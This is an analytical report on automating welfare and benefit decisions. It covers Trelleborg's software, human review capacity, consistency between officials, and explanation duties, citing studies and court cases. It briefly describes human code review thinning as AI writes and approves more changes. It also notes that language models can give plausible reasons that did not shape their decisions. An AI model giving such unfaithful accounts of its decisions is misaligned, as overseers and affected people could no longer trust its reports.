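A fully autonomous structure needs no reviewers for first decisions, but it still needs people to handle appeals. If 300 tenants a month appeal and each appeal takes two hours, that is 600 hours of work a month, enough to occupy five officials. An agency that no longer needs 28 jobs for first decisions would therefore save 23 jobs overall.

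### Trelleborg before and after the robot

Trelleborg, a town of about 45,000 people in southern Sweden, is a well-known case of automation shortening waits. In 2017 it began using software to decide applications for social assistance, Sweden's means-tested support of last resort. New applicants first meet a caseworker and then reapply online every month. AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden’s cities embrace automation of welfare* explains that the software compares each reapplication with the previous month's and with records from other agencies. If the applicant's situation has changed significantly, the software passes the case to a caseworker. The municipality says decisions that could previously take two days can now take less than a minute.

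That comparison covers only the cases the software finishes. *Digital Discretion* (Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen, 2022) reports that the software handled 30% of online applications entirely and 85% at least partly. *Handling welfare support with RPA* (Schlyter, 2018), by Trelleborg's unit manager, gives monthly figures from January to August. The software did the calculation in 63% to 79% of cases, but the decision and payment in only 26% to 37%. About three quarters of applications came in online in 2017, so if the 30% figure also holds for that year, the software decided between a fifth and a quarter of all applications.

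If the time taken for 30% of decisions falls from two days to a minute and the rest still take two days, the average falls to 1.4 days. The real improvement could be larger, because caseworkers with fewer easy files should reach the difficult ones sooner, or smaller, because the applications the software can finish were presumably already the quicker ones.

The "before" figure is uncertain too. UiPath, which supplied the automation software, gives the earlier decision time as eight days, not two. Nobody quoting the figures explains the difference, but both may be right if they describe different years. Trelleborg had streamlined its process before introducing the software, and if this cut the wait from eight days to two, most of the gain came before automation.

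Several other changes would have shortened waits on their own. In 2015 the municipality introduced online applications and moved social assistance from the social services office to its labour market agency. It also stopped asking every applicant to prove their income and expenses, and instead checked about one application in ten. A manager told Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen that those checks could make a decision take longer than normal, so doing fewer of them must have saved time. In May 2019 the municipality began requiring certain documents again for new applications.

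Demand may also have changed. Schlyter's slides show that the number of people leaving social assistance for work or study rose from 369 in 2016 to 450 in 2017, while payments fell by 11%. If fewer people were applying, the queue would have been shorter even without the robot. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen think more people supporting themselves may explain part of the lower cost, but they did not measure how much.

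According to Eticas Foundation's *Trelleborg automated social benefits management*, which cites earlier work by AlgorithmWatch, the number of caseworkers fell from 11 to three. This drop may overstate the rise in throughput per person, because the municipality moved staff to other work. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen describe caseworkers who now concentrated on helping people find jobs. Staff still had to do part of the old assessment in meetings with job seekers, because the software checks whether the applicant has a working activity plan.

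### Gains without removing the official

Other Swedish municipalities have kept an official's final approval. *Robothandläggare i socialtjänsten* (Arnelid, 2021) explains that, under the usual reading of municipal law at the time, a robot could only propose a decision, which a social worker then had to review. If most of Trelleborg's gain came from removing the official, these municipalities should have gained little.

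Software vendors report large gains in two Swedish municipalities. UiPath's *The Municipality of Strängnäs saves SEK 4 million a year via automation* reports that processing time fell by about two thirds, with staff still making the final decision. Blue Prism says applicants in Mölndal now receive money in three to five days instead of three weeks. Both companies are promoting their own products, and neither separates the software's effect from that of other changes. Even so, large gains are plausible when staff keep the final decision. If an official spends 40 minutes collecting records and five minutes deciding, automating the collection saves eight times as much work as removing the decision.

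Independent researchers are less enthusiastic. Svensson (2023), in *Digital automatisering i kommunal socialtjänst*, interviewed politicians, managers and caseworkers in five municipalities in 2020 and again in 2022. All five had introduced online applications and software robots to become more efficient. She doubts that they did, because the technology took a lot of resources. Stranz, Germundsson and colleagues (2024), in *Automatisering av ekonomiskt bistånd*, examined 800 cases from four municipalities, half from before automation and half from after. They conclude that the robots can take over some of social workers' administration, but that people remain essential for individual assessments.

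Switching to automation can also reduce capacity. When Kungsbacka, another Swedish town, introduced the Trelleborg model in 2018, 12 of its 16 social workers left in protest, and most did not come back. They objected to the reorganisation and questioned whether automated decisions were legal. AlgorithmWatch notes that the town had still not implemented full automation in early 2020, so it lost experienced staff before it had a system that could do their work.

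Agencies also measure processing time from different starting points. Kela, Finland's benefits agency, promises a decision on social assistance within seven working days, but its *The processing time for social assistance applications* explains that this period begins only when the agency has the application and all the supporting documents. An applicant who spends three weeks getting a letter from a landlord can therefore wait a month while the agency still meets its target. Automation that fetches the documents could save the applicant those three weeks without changing the official processing time. An agency can also record an hour saved when an online form has shifted an hour of typing from a clerk to an applicant.

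### When output grows faster than review

Human review becomes harder to sustain when an agency loses staff or its software produces more output to check. In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because government no longer has the resources. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rojas wants AI agents to do the work and then report back to staff. He would give the agents minimal privileges and let them run without a person only if the agency had analysed its networks and had a strong framework for managing risk.

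Rojas was discussing AI tools and network security, so his remark isn't evidence about benefit claims. An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection argued for humans in the loop at the same event. Rojas is right that an agency can't review everything with a shrinking staff and a growing workload. If the example agency lost 14 of its 28 reviewers, its backlog would grow by nearly 5,000 claims a month unless each review took half as long. This is a reason not to review everything, but such an agency can still choose what its remaining staff review.

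*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this pressure at a private software company, following 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally checks before the firm adopts it. The study used the firm's records of 196,212 pull requests and of who used AI tools and when.

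Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

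The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. Careful review therefore grew roughly with the number of reviewers and hardly at all with the amount of work to review. Late in the study, the firm also began letting AI review and approve some changes automatically.

The effect on quality is unclear. Developers later reversed about the same share of changes as before, and they did not seem to fix AI-written changes unusually often. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss many defects and give little indication of whether the code will be easy to maintain. Developers can also revert a bad change much more easily than an agency can find a family whose claim it wrongly refused last year.

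The study covers a single firm that was keen on AI and paid for unlimited use, and the researchers did not assign the tools at random. They estimate AI's effect on output by comparing each developer before and after adoption with colleagues in the same months, but they only describe the trends in human review. The study therefore can't show how much of the decline in review an agency should expect.

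The parallel is also closer for public work in which software creates the cases, as AI tools did at the firm. In fraud detection and traffic enforcement, an agency can double its accusations overnight by lowering a threshold, even if it has nobody to check the extra ones. Housing claims, by contrast, come from tenants, and faster software doesn't make many more people eligible.

### Time to a correct final decision

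Suppose the example agency's machine wrongly refuses a tenant's claim within a minute. She takes three weeks to write an appeal, the agency takes 12 weeks to decide it, and the money arrives a week later, 16 weeks after the refusal. If she had instead waited ten days for an official who phoned her and decided correctly, she would have had her money more than three months earlier. In Michigan, claimants whom MiDAS wrongly accused of fraud in late 2013 could wait more than two years for a correction, because the agency did not review the computer's findings until 2016.

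This doesn't justify making everybody wait. If reviewing all claims adds ten days to each, the agency's 10,000 monthly applicants wait a combined 100,000 extra days. The officials in the earlier example removed only eight wrong decisions, which would save 896 days of waiting even if each had led to a 16-week appeal.

The average time to a correct final decision is also misleading, because it leaves out people who never get one. In the example agency's fully autonomous system, 200 tenants a month get too little and 40 of them appeal. The other 160 have no correction date, so they are not counted in the average. If fewer people appealed, the average would fall and the agency would look faster.

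A better measure is the share of all claims with a correct decision after a given time. For the fully autonomous system, this share is 96% on the first day and 96.4% after 16 weeks, once appeals are over. An agency would have to estimate these shares from careful random audits, which would also show whether a slower structure ends up with more correct decisions or just reaches the same ones later.

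### Reviewing only refusals

The agency needs fewer officials if they review only the decisions where errors do the most harm. Suppose the example agency's machine proposes to refuse 1,000 claims a month, 100 of them wrongly, and the agency lets it grant the other 9,000 immediately. At 20 minutes each, reviewing the refusals would take 333 hours a month, which requires three officials instead of 28. A claim would wait an average of about 80 minutes of review time before an official started on it. The agency would need cover for absences, because two officials can review only 720 claims a month.

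Suppose phone calls and missing papers bring the delay to two days. Of the applicants delayed, 900 aren't entitled to anything, and the 100 entitled tenants wait 200 days in total. If officials catch half of the wrongful refusals, 50 tenants get their benefit without appealing. Without the review, and with one in five appealing, ten of those 50 would have waited 16 weeks each, or 1,120 days in total, and the other 40 would have got nothing. The review costs more than salaries, because if officials wrongly override 2% of the 900 correct refusals, they will grant 18 claims that they should have refused.

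Trelleborg arrived at something similar for technical reasons. A manager there told Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen that positive decisions were much easier to program, and caseworkers still had to handle complicated negative ones.

Having officials review only adverse decisions saves time when most decisions are grants, though it saves less if partial awards also need review. Reviewing only irreversible decisions, such as those that take away a family's home, also saves time because there are usually few of them. But in a system that issues fines, debts or fraud findings, almost every decision is adverse, so officials would still have to review nearly all of them.

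An agency can limit how many cases its software opens. Three officials who spend 20 minutes on each case can examine 1,080 accusations a month. If the software flags 5,000, the agency can hire 11 more officials, or it can pursue the 1,000 with the strongest evidence and drop the rest.

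## Consistency between like cases

Two tenants with the same rent, income and household should get the same housing benefit, whichever official decides the claim, but officials often decide similar cases differently. A fixed program removes this kind of unfairness because it always produces the same result for the same facts. However, if one of its rules is faulty, it repeats the error for everyone the rule affects.

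### Bias and noise

Statisticians divide error into two parts. Bias is the average error across a set of decisions, and in this sense it doesn't imply that anyone is prejudiced. Noise is the scatter of errors around that average. It can arise because one official is stricter than another, or because the same official decides the same file differently on Monday morning and Friday afternoon.

Say a tenant is entitled to €300 a month and four officials work out the award separately. Two of them arrive at €290 and two at €350. The average is €320, so the bias is €20. Every award is €30 away from the average, so the noise, measured as a standard deviation, is €30. To get the mean squared error, we square each official's error and take the average, which gives 1,300. Bias and noise add up to the same figure:

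mean squared error = bias² + noise² = 400 + 900 = 1,300

This always works because each official's error is the bias plus that official's difference from the average, and those differences add up to zero across the group.

A program that awards €320 every time has the same bias as the officials but no noise, so its mean squared error is 400. A program that awards €350 every time is just as consistent, but its mean squared error is 2,500, nearly twice that of the officials. In this example, a perfectly consistent program has a lower mean squared error than the officials only if its award is wrong by less than about €36.

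An agency can learn about the noise in its decisions without knowing the right answers. If two officials separately decide the same 200 claims and disagree on 24, at least one of them must be wrong on each of those 24, so their average error rate is at least 6%. It could be much higher, since the officials may share a bias and both be wrong on claims where they agree.

### How far officials differ

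Agencies rarely give the same case to two adjudicators, but some assign cases at random, which is nearly as useful for measuring consistency. Over enough cases, each adjudicator should get a similar mix of strong and weak claims, so large differences in their grant rates must come from the adjudicators.

US asylum cases are the best-known example of officials deciding like cases differently. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. It compared decision-makers in the same office who had each decided many applications from the same country. In one regional office, 60% of the officers had grant rates for Chinese applicants more than 50% above or below the office's average.

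The table combines the 2007 results with newer figures for immigration judges from *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), by the nonprofit research project TRAC.

| Who decided | Applicants | Lowest grant rate | Highest grant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum officers in one regional office | Chinese | 0% | 68% |
| Miami immigration judges, 2000–2004 | Colombian | 5% | 88% |
| San Francisco immigration judges, six years to August 2025 | All | 4.8% | 97.1% |
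| New York immigration judges, six years to August 2025 | All | 2.6% | 92.4% |

If the two Miami judges had decided the same cases, they would have disagreed on at least 83 out of every 100. By the same reasoning as before, their average error rate would have been at least 41%, assuming each asylum claim has a right answer.

The newer figures need more caution because they combine all nationalities. TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) warns that some judges handle specialised caseloads, and that the comparison depends on courts assigning cases at random, as the government claims they do. Judges may also have served in different years, and the national grant rate was falling. However, chance alone can't explain a gap of 90 points. TRAC includes only judges with at least 100 decisions, and a judge who decided 100 cases by tossing a coin would usually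 grant between 40 and 60 of them.

The gap between the highest and lowest rates also exaggerates how much typical judges differ, especially in large courts, which are more likely to have an extreme judge. But court size doesn't fully explain the gap. El Paso and Tucson each had five judges in the 2024 figures, yet the strictest and most lenient were 66 points apart in El Paso and 16 points apart in Tucson.

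The spread in disability benefit decisions is smaller but still very large. When the US Social Security Administration rejects a claim, the claimant can eventually appeal to an administrative law judge. *Social Security Disability* (2017), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, estimated that a typical claim's chance of success could vary by as much as 46 percentage points depending on the judge, after adjusting for differences between claimants, judges and hearing offices. Agency officials replied that this was unsurprising, given how complex the appeals are. The conference paper *Social Security Disability* gives the same estimate for 2007 to 2015 and adds that the variation fell by five points over the period.

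More recent figures lack that adjustment. According to Chronicle Legal, which compiles official data on the judges, approval rates ranged from 8.6% to 98.2% in the year to July 2026. Some of this range comes from differences in the cases and in how well lawyers represented the claimants, so it doesn't show that judges have become less consistent with one another since the audit.

Asylum and disability decisions depend on whether an official believes a witness or how the official reads medical evidence. Housing benefit decisions are mostly arithmetic, so the example agency's officials should differ much less. Agencies can also reduce noise without automation. TRAC reports that a concerted effort by the immigration courts, urged by the attorney general, seemed to narrow the differences between judges while it lasted. It suspects that later pressure to decide faster may have widened them again.

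Less noise doesn't necessarily mean better decisions, though. By June 2026, judges were denying 94% of asylum cases, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026). With so few cases granted, an applicant's result depends less on which judge hears the case, but this would also be true if every judge were refusing people who deserved asylum.

### The same mistake in every matching case

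A fixed program eliminates variation between officials' decisions, but only for claims with the same data. People in similar circumstances can have different records. For example, if the tax office records one tenant's bonus as salary and another's as a one-off payment, the program may pay two equally poor tenants different amounts.

An automated system also repeats its mistakes in every like case. A large example occurred in 2023 in Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, which the states run under federal rules. States must try to renew each person's coverage automatically, using data they already hold, and send a form if the data aren't sufficient.

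Children can qualify at higher family incomes than their parents. If a family's income is now too high for the parents but still low enough for the children, a correct system would renew the children automatically and ask the parents for more information. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *State Response Due Today on Ex Parte Noncompliance Issue Impacting Kids Coverage* (2023) explains that some states' systems instead tested the household as a unit. If they couldn't renew every member automatically, they renewed nobody. If the family then didn't return the renewal form, everyone lost coverage, including children whom the state's data showed to be eligible.

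By 21 September 2023, 29 states and Washington, D.C., had acknowledged the problem, and about 500,000 people were due to regain coverage, according to HFMA's *CMS pressures states to restore Medicaid coverage for some beneficiaries*. America's Essential Hospitals says the total includes both children and adults, though some accounts describe them all as children. It also says states were still working out the exact number.

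The total also leaves out some states with serious problems. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *CMS Takes Swift Action to Require States to Address Medicaid Auto-Renewal Errors* (2023) reports that Georgia had admitted the error but was still assessing its extent. Texas wasn't counted because it said it tested people individually, but it was renewing hardly anyone automatically and had already ended coverage for at least 500,000 children. Some of those children may have been ineligible, so it would be wrong to add them to the half-million total.

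Caseworkers would surely have made mistakes too, but it is very unlikely that they would all have made this one. However, a uniform mistake is easier to correct once somebody finds it. The federal agency could describe the error in a letter to every state, and states could search for households that matched it. If thousands of caseworkers had each made different mistakes, somebody would have had to reread the files. Even so, a federal official expected some states to need several months to fix their systems.

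### Refused everywhere

An applicant wrongly refused because of noise may succeed by trying again. If officials wrongly refuse 5% of entitled applicants purely by chance, only one in 400 will be refused twice in a row. By contrast, a program that wrongly refuses a self-employed tenant in March will refuse her again in April if her records have not changed.

The problem grows when several organisations use the same program. If ten landlords each wrongly reject 10% of good tenants, and their mistakes are independent, a good tenant has a one in ten billion chance of being rejected by all ten. If all ten buy the same screening software, and it also wrongly rejects 10%, one good tenant in ten can't rent from any of them. None of the landlords would notice the change, because each one's error rate stays the same.

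In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Creel and Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision by one organisation usually doesn't wrong the person it affects, who can go elsewhere. It becomes a serious moral concern when the same algorithm, or different algorithms trained on the same data, shuts a person out of a broad range of opportunities. They suggest making such systems less uniform, for example by adding some randomness.

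The argument describes a real risk for governments, but its remedy of randomizing decisions suits them poorly. A tenant usually has only one housing-benefit agency, so a single faulty program can shut her out completely. Yet if the law entitles her to €300, the agency can hardly hold a lottery over whether she gets it. A better safeguard is an appeal that does not rely solely on the original program and data, especially where agencies share records and a family can lose several benefits at once because of one wrong entry.

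### How review brings the scatter back

An official who can override a consistent program can make its results inconsistent again. In the earlier example, the agency's officials overrode 2% of correct proposals and caught half of the wrong ones. Two tenants with identical cases would then get different decisions about 4% of the time if the program's proposal was correct, and half the time if it was wrong. When the proposal was wrong, this inconsistency is an improvement, because without review both tenants would have got the wrong decision.

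Overrides do more damage when they vary between groups of people, as they did with Kentucky's bail recommendations. The state recommended release without money bail for everyone who scored below 14 on a 24-point risk checklist. Judges could override this by phoning a court officer with a reason, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough (Albright, 2025, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*).

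*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, examines the recommendation's effect by race in about 142,000 cases. It compares the change in bail decisions for defendants below the cut-off with the change for those above it, who got no recommendation. The recommendation made release without money bail 17.5 percentage points more likely for white defendants and 9.4 points more likely for Black defendants. Before the recommendation, judges had treated Black and white defendants below the cut-off about equally.

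Black defendants had higher risk scores on average, so there would have been some racial gap in release even if judges had always followed the recommendations. Albright calculates that Black defendants would then have been 3.3 percentage points less likely to be released without money bail, whereas the actual gap was 9.3 points.

Most of the racial difference in the recommendation's effect arose because judges in counties with more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often for everybody, rather than because individual judges followed it for white defendants and ignored it for Black ones. When Albright's analysis accounted for differences in how each judge responded to the recommendation, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. More than half of Kentucky's counties had fewer than 5% Black defendants, while a few had over 30%, so differences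 between courthouses produced a racial gap across the state.

Albright suggests that these elected judges may have felt the recommendation gave them less political protection in more racially mixed places. The results fit this explanation, but the study didn't test it directly. The remaining quarter of the difference could also reflect unequal treatment by the same judge, since a statistically insignificant result doesn't rule that out.

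The recommendation still made judges more lenient towards both groups, so removing it would have closed the gap but made decisions harsher for nearly everyone. But a state that checked only whether the checklist treated people equally would have missed the problem. An agency with human review needs to compare final decisions across groups, offices and individual officials.

### Whether a language model repeats itself

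Unlike a fixed-rule program, a language model may give different answers when given the same data. It writes by repeatedly choosing among likely next words, and a setting called temperature controls how random each choice is. At a temperature of zero, it should always choose the most likely word.

Even setting the temperature to zero doesn't make a language model's answers fully repeatable. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, wrote 500 questions based on real court cases. Each question gave the facts and both parties' arguments and asked who should win. Given exactly the same question at that setting, gpt-4o, claude-3.5 and gemini-1.5 sometimes favoured one party and sometimes the other.

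The questions were deliberately hard, and human judges might well have disagreed on many of them. Most housing claims are easier, and companies have since replaced all three models. The study is therefore better evidence that an agency needs to test a model for consistency than of how often a current model would change its answer.

The wording of a question can also make a model's answers inconsistent. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested whether a range of newer models could answer questions about the ordinary meaning of words, which courts often rely on to interpret a law. The answers changed depending on how the researchers phrased the question. They add that even without this instability, judges should be wary of a system that is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no reliable sign of its confidence.

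For a benefits agency, a model's sensitivity to wording could be worse than random variation in its decisions. One tenant writes "my son stays with me half the week" and another writes "my son lives with me half the week". If the model counts only the second son as part of the household, the award depends on the verb. Tenants who write fluently or know the official terms might then do better on average, which would make the inconsistency a bias against everyone else.

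An agency can measure a model's noise much more easily than an official's. It can run the same claim through the model a hundred times in an afternoon, whereas an official would remember the file. It can also check whether the decision changes when it alters details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the documents, and it can run the same saved claims through a new version before switching to it.

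Taking a majority vote over several runs makes a model's decisions more consistent. If a model grants a borderline claim on 90% of runs, two identical tenants get different answers 18% of the time. With the majority of three runs, this falls to about 5%. But voting doesn't improve accuracy in cases the model usually gets wrong. If it wrongly refuses an entitled tenant on 60% of runs, the majority of three refuses her about 65% of the time, and with enough runs she would almost always be refused, so a random error becomes a systematic one.

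A system is usually safer if the model only reads the lease and a fixed formula sets the award. If the tenant confirms the rent the model extracted, the same confirmed rent will always lead to the same award.

### When the same treatment is unfair

Some differences between decisions are deliberate. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, describes a dilemma that Lipsky identified in street-level bureaucracies. Officials are supposed to treat everyone equally by following rules, but also to respond to each person's circumstances, and doing more of one means doing less of the other. Algorithms follow rules set in advance, so they can't adapt to unforeseen situations.

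Two tenants may have the same rent and the same recorded wages, even though one tenant's employer went bankrupt without paying the last two months' wages. A program that uses only recorded wages gives both tenants the same housing benefit. It applies its rule consistently, but the cases differ in how much money each tenant has for rent, which is what matters for housing benefit.

The need to respond to individual circumstances is a good reason not to measure fairness by uniform results alone, but it is a weaker defence of the differences researchers have found between officials. If officials are responding to circumstances, two who read the same file should mostly notice the same things. Differences that depend on who opens the file are noise. Individual circumstances can't explain why one Miami judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%, because cases were assigned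 to the judges at random. Officials can also respond to the wrong circumstances, as Dutch officials did when they gave a girl a smaller grant because she could sew.

An agency can make exceptions and still treat like cases alike if it keeps track of them. When an official assessing a tenant's income disregards wages that a bankrupt employer never paid, the official can record the reason, and the agency can decide whether the next tenant in that position should get the same treatment. If so, it can search for earlier tenants who missed out and add the exception to the program. The first such tenant still depends on an official noticing the problem and on someone being able to act on it.

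Forcing officials towards the same grant rate would be a poor way to make them decide like cases alike, because two judges could each grant half of the same set of cases and still disagree on every one. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found differences between asylum adjudicators, but recommended better training and more effective, independent review on appeal rather than quotas.

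## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

An appeal can correct a wrong decision only if the person affected has some idea of what went wrong. A letter that says only "not eligible" doesn't help a tenant check the decision or work out what to do next. If it also says that the agency counted €2,150 of monthly income, she can compare that figure with her payslips and, if it is wrong, send in the right one or appeal. If the figure is right, she knows why she was refused and whether to apply again when her hours fall.

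American courts have linked the duty to give reasons to the right to appeal since *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the Supreme Court held that welfare recipients are entitled to notice of the reasons, and a hearing, before the government stops their benefits. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (Brown, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) quotes a later appeals court's test that the notice must be detailed enough for the person to prepare a response. This test doesn't require an agency to explain everything about its software.

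### One refusal, four explanations

Suppose the example agency refuses a tenant who lives with her daughter. The income limit for two people is €2,000 a month. The tenant normally earns €1,850, but in August her employer also paid her €300 it had owed her since spring, and the agency used her August wages. One-off payments don't count under the agency's rules, so the refusal is wrong. The explanation she can get depends on how the agency reached the decision.

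| Kind of explanation | What the tenant might receive | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Official's written reasons | "Your income is above the limit for your household." | Suspect a mistake about income, but not find it |
| Trace of the rules applied | "August wages: €2,150. Limit for two people: €2,000. Claim refused." | Point to the €300 |
| Attributions for a statistical score | "Average claim: 0.30. Income: +0.28. Recent change of job: +0.15. District: +0.08. Your score: 0.81. We refuse claims from 0.80." | See that income mattered, but not which figure the agency used |
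| Agent's log | "Opened tax record. Opened lease. Checked register. Refused claim. Sent letter." | See that the agent never asked for a payslip, but not why it treated August as typical |

The official's letter could have been the best of the four. If she had phoned the employer, she could have explained what she learned and why it did or didn't matter. But she may have seen "refuse" on her screen, clicked "approve" to accept the refusal, and then looked for a sentence to justify it. The tenant would receive the same letter in both cases.

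The rule trace works well here because it shows the wrong number, although it can't flag that number as wrong. Solozobov (2026) points out in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* that such a record accurately reflects the data a system received, which may differ from the data it should have received. Only the tenant knows about the back pay, so the trace is useful only if she sees it.

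Attributions are harder to use. A common method, SHAP, estimates how much each input moves the score away from the average by comparing the model's predictions with and without that input, across many combinations of the other inputs. The results are a simplified description of a model that may combine its inputs in complicated ways. Added to the average, they equal the score, so they look like a calculation the agency carried out. The tenant can't do much with "district: +0.08" on her own, but her lawyer might be able to use it to challenge the decision, because where she lives has nothing to do with whether her income is too high.

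Solozobov notes that agent logs record what an agent did but not why it had permission to do it. Asking the agent to write out its reasons may not solve this, because language models can produce plausible reasons that had no influence on the result. A safer approach is to tie the reasons to checks by ordinary software. If a fixed formula compares the income with the limit, that step has a reliable record even when an agent handled everything else.

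### A phone contract for €10 a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on how much an organisation must explain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her as a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information she received, including a score, did not explain the refusal, because according to the Austrian court that referred the case, it suggested that her credit was very good.

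The Court held that EU data protection law gives people in her position a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, and the organisation can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse. For a credit profile like this one, the Court suggested it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

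For the refused tenant, an answer of that kind might be "We counted €2,150, and you would have qualified with €2,000 or less." She would quickly find the mistake. An agency can produce the same sort of answer for a statistical model without examining its inner workings, by lowering the income in steps until the score falls below 0.80. But a lower income, a longer time in the same job or a different district might each have the same effect, and the agency chooses which one to mention. If an agent's answer varies from one run to the next, a single rerun with a changed input is weak evidence that the change altered the answer.

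The customer also wanted to check that the explanation was true. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she needed the formula, her own value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice ruled that when a company claims such information is a trade secret, or when it concerns other people, the company must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. Austria couldn't keep a general rule that denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The compromise seems sensible, since most people want a short answer and few could check a formula, but nobody compares the short answer with the real system unless somebody complains.

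The right covers public agencies as well as companies, but the ruling concerns decisions that software makes alone. An agency whose officials approve every refusal may therefore owe the tenant less information about the software, even if those officials know no more about it than she does.

### Why the claim went to an official

In a hybrid structure, an explanation should also cover why the case went to an official or stayed with the machine. Suppose the example agency's filter sent the tenant's file to an official because her August wages were 16% higher than in July. If the letter had included that reason, she would have thought of the back pay immediately. If the machine had refused her claim without sending it to an official, it would help her to know that, because her appeal would be the first chance for a person to notice the mistake.

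Agencies often leave routing out of their explanations, partly because they see it as a way of organising their own work. But it can affect how long people wait and how closely somebody examines their file. As the Canadian visa system showed, applicants may be unable to find out whether software sorted their applications.

The records can also be hard to put together. Solozobov gives the example of a payment with a fraud risk score of 0.72, which goes through because the threshold for review is 0.75. If the payment turns out to be fraudulent, an investigator needs to know whether the score was wrong or the threshold was unsuitable for that type of payment. But one system may have logged the score and another the threshold, in different formats, and they may keep their records for different lengths of time. Data scientists usually look after the model and a business or compliance team sets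 the threshold, so there may be nobody who can explain both.

The need to keep fraud checks secret is a better reason for saying little. If the agency published the exact wage change that triggers a review, dishonest claimants could stay just below it. This justifies keeping the threshold secret, but the agency can still tell a tenant after the decision that an official looked at her claim because her wages had gone up.

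### Which records are available

Solozobov compares four kinds of system by the records they produce without extra tools. In the table, which simplifies the ratings, "partly" means the organisation would have to add something, such as better logging, and "no" means the record can't be recovered or the relevant process stays hidden inside the model.

| Record | Fixed rules | Model combined with rules | Model with human review | AI agents |
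|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and context | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Decision logic | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Thresholds or boundaries | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Signs of decision quality | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Overrides and escalations | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Time and order of events | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Share rated "yes" | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

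These figures are one author's judgments within a framework he developed for fraud detection, and he didn't measure them in working systems. They also depend on how he counts "partly". If it earns half a point, the scores become 0.92, 0.75, 0.58 and 0.17. The order is the same, but the model with human review no longer looks so bad, because it mostly lacks additional record-keeping. The zero for agents applies to systems in which several agents delegate work to one another. A single agent with a fixed list of permitted steps may do better.

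A "yes" can also mean only that a result is repeatable. The decision logic of a reviewed model gets a "yes" because somebody can store the model, run it again and get the same score. That helps an auditor, but a tenant who scored 0.81 still doesn't know why.

Systems with more human involvement don't consistently rank higher. Fixed rules do best whether or not an official approves the result, and a model with a human reviewer does worse than a more automated system that combines a model with rules. Solozobov acknowledges that the records can't show whether a review was real or only a formality.

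### Simple software that nobody explained

Agencies in two American states failed to explain even fairly simple software. In January 2016, Arkansas replaced nurses' judgment with an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled and elderly people could get through Medicaid. The algorithm grouped people by their diagnosis and their answers to an assessment. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32, although his condition hadn't changed.

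Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who sued Arkansas, says in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that nobody on the state's staff could explain how the algorithm worked until more than a year and a half after it came into use. This is his account, not a court's finding. If he is right, the state defended its notices at a federal trial in October 2016 when none of its staff could explain the calculation behind them.

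The claimant in that trial, Ethel Jacobs, won only in part. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas' *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), the judge ruled for her on the inadequate notices but against her on the claim that the state had no ascertainable standards, meaning written standards clear enough for people to check a decision against. Brown and colleagues explain that the state had to name the specific factors behind each person's cut, with references to the assessment and the algorithm. It didn't have to provide a general account of how the algorithm worked. (A state court later stopped Arkansas from using the system, but because the state hadn't properly announced the change of method.)

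Reasons for individual decisions would not have revealed some of the system's worst faults. AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018) reports that the system failed to account properly for cerebral palsy and diabetes, and that its code contained several errors. These problems emerged only during the litigation, after careful examination of the code and technical documents. A notice could have accurately listed Ledgerwood's answers and his group without indicating that the grouping was faulty. Such reasons help people find mistakes in their own data, but somebody has to be able to examine the system to find mistakes in its rules.

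Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor who designs such systems, agrees that most people can't easily understand the algorithm but doesn't see this as a problem. "My washing machine isn't simple," he says in IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*. But people can judge a washing machine by looking at the clothes, whereas someone who loses 24 hours of care a week can tell that the remaining hours are too few, but not whether the software made a mistake or the state decided to pay for less. Fries does favour letting people adjust the results, and he criticises Arkansas for ignoring his advice on how to introduce the system.

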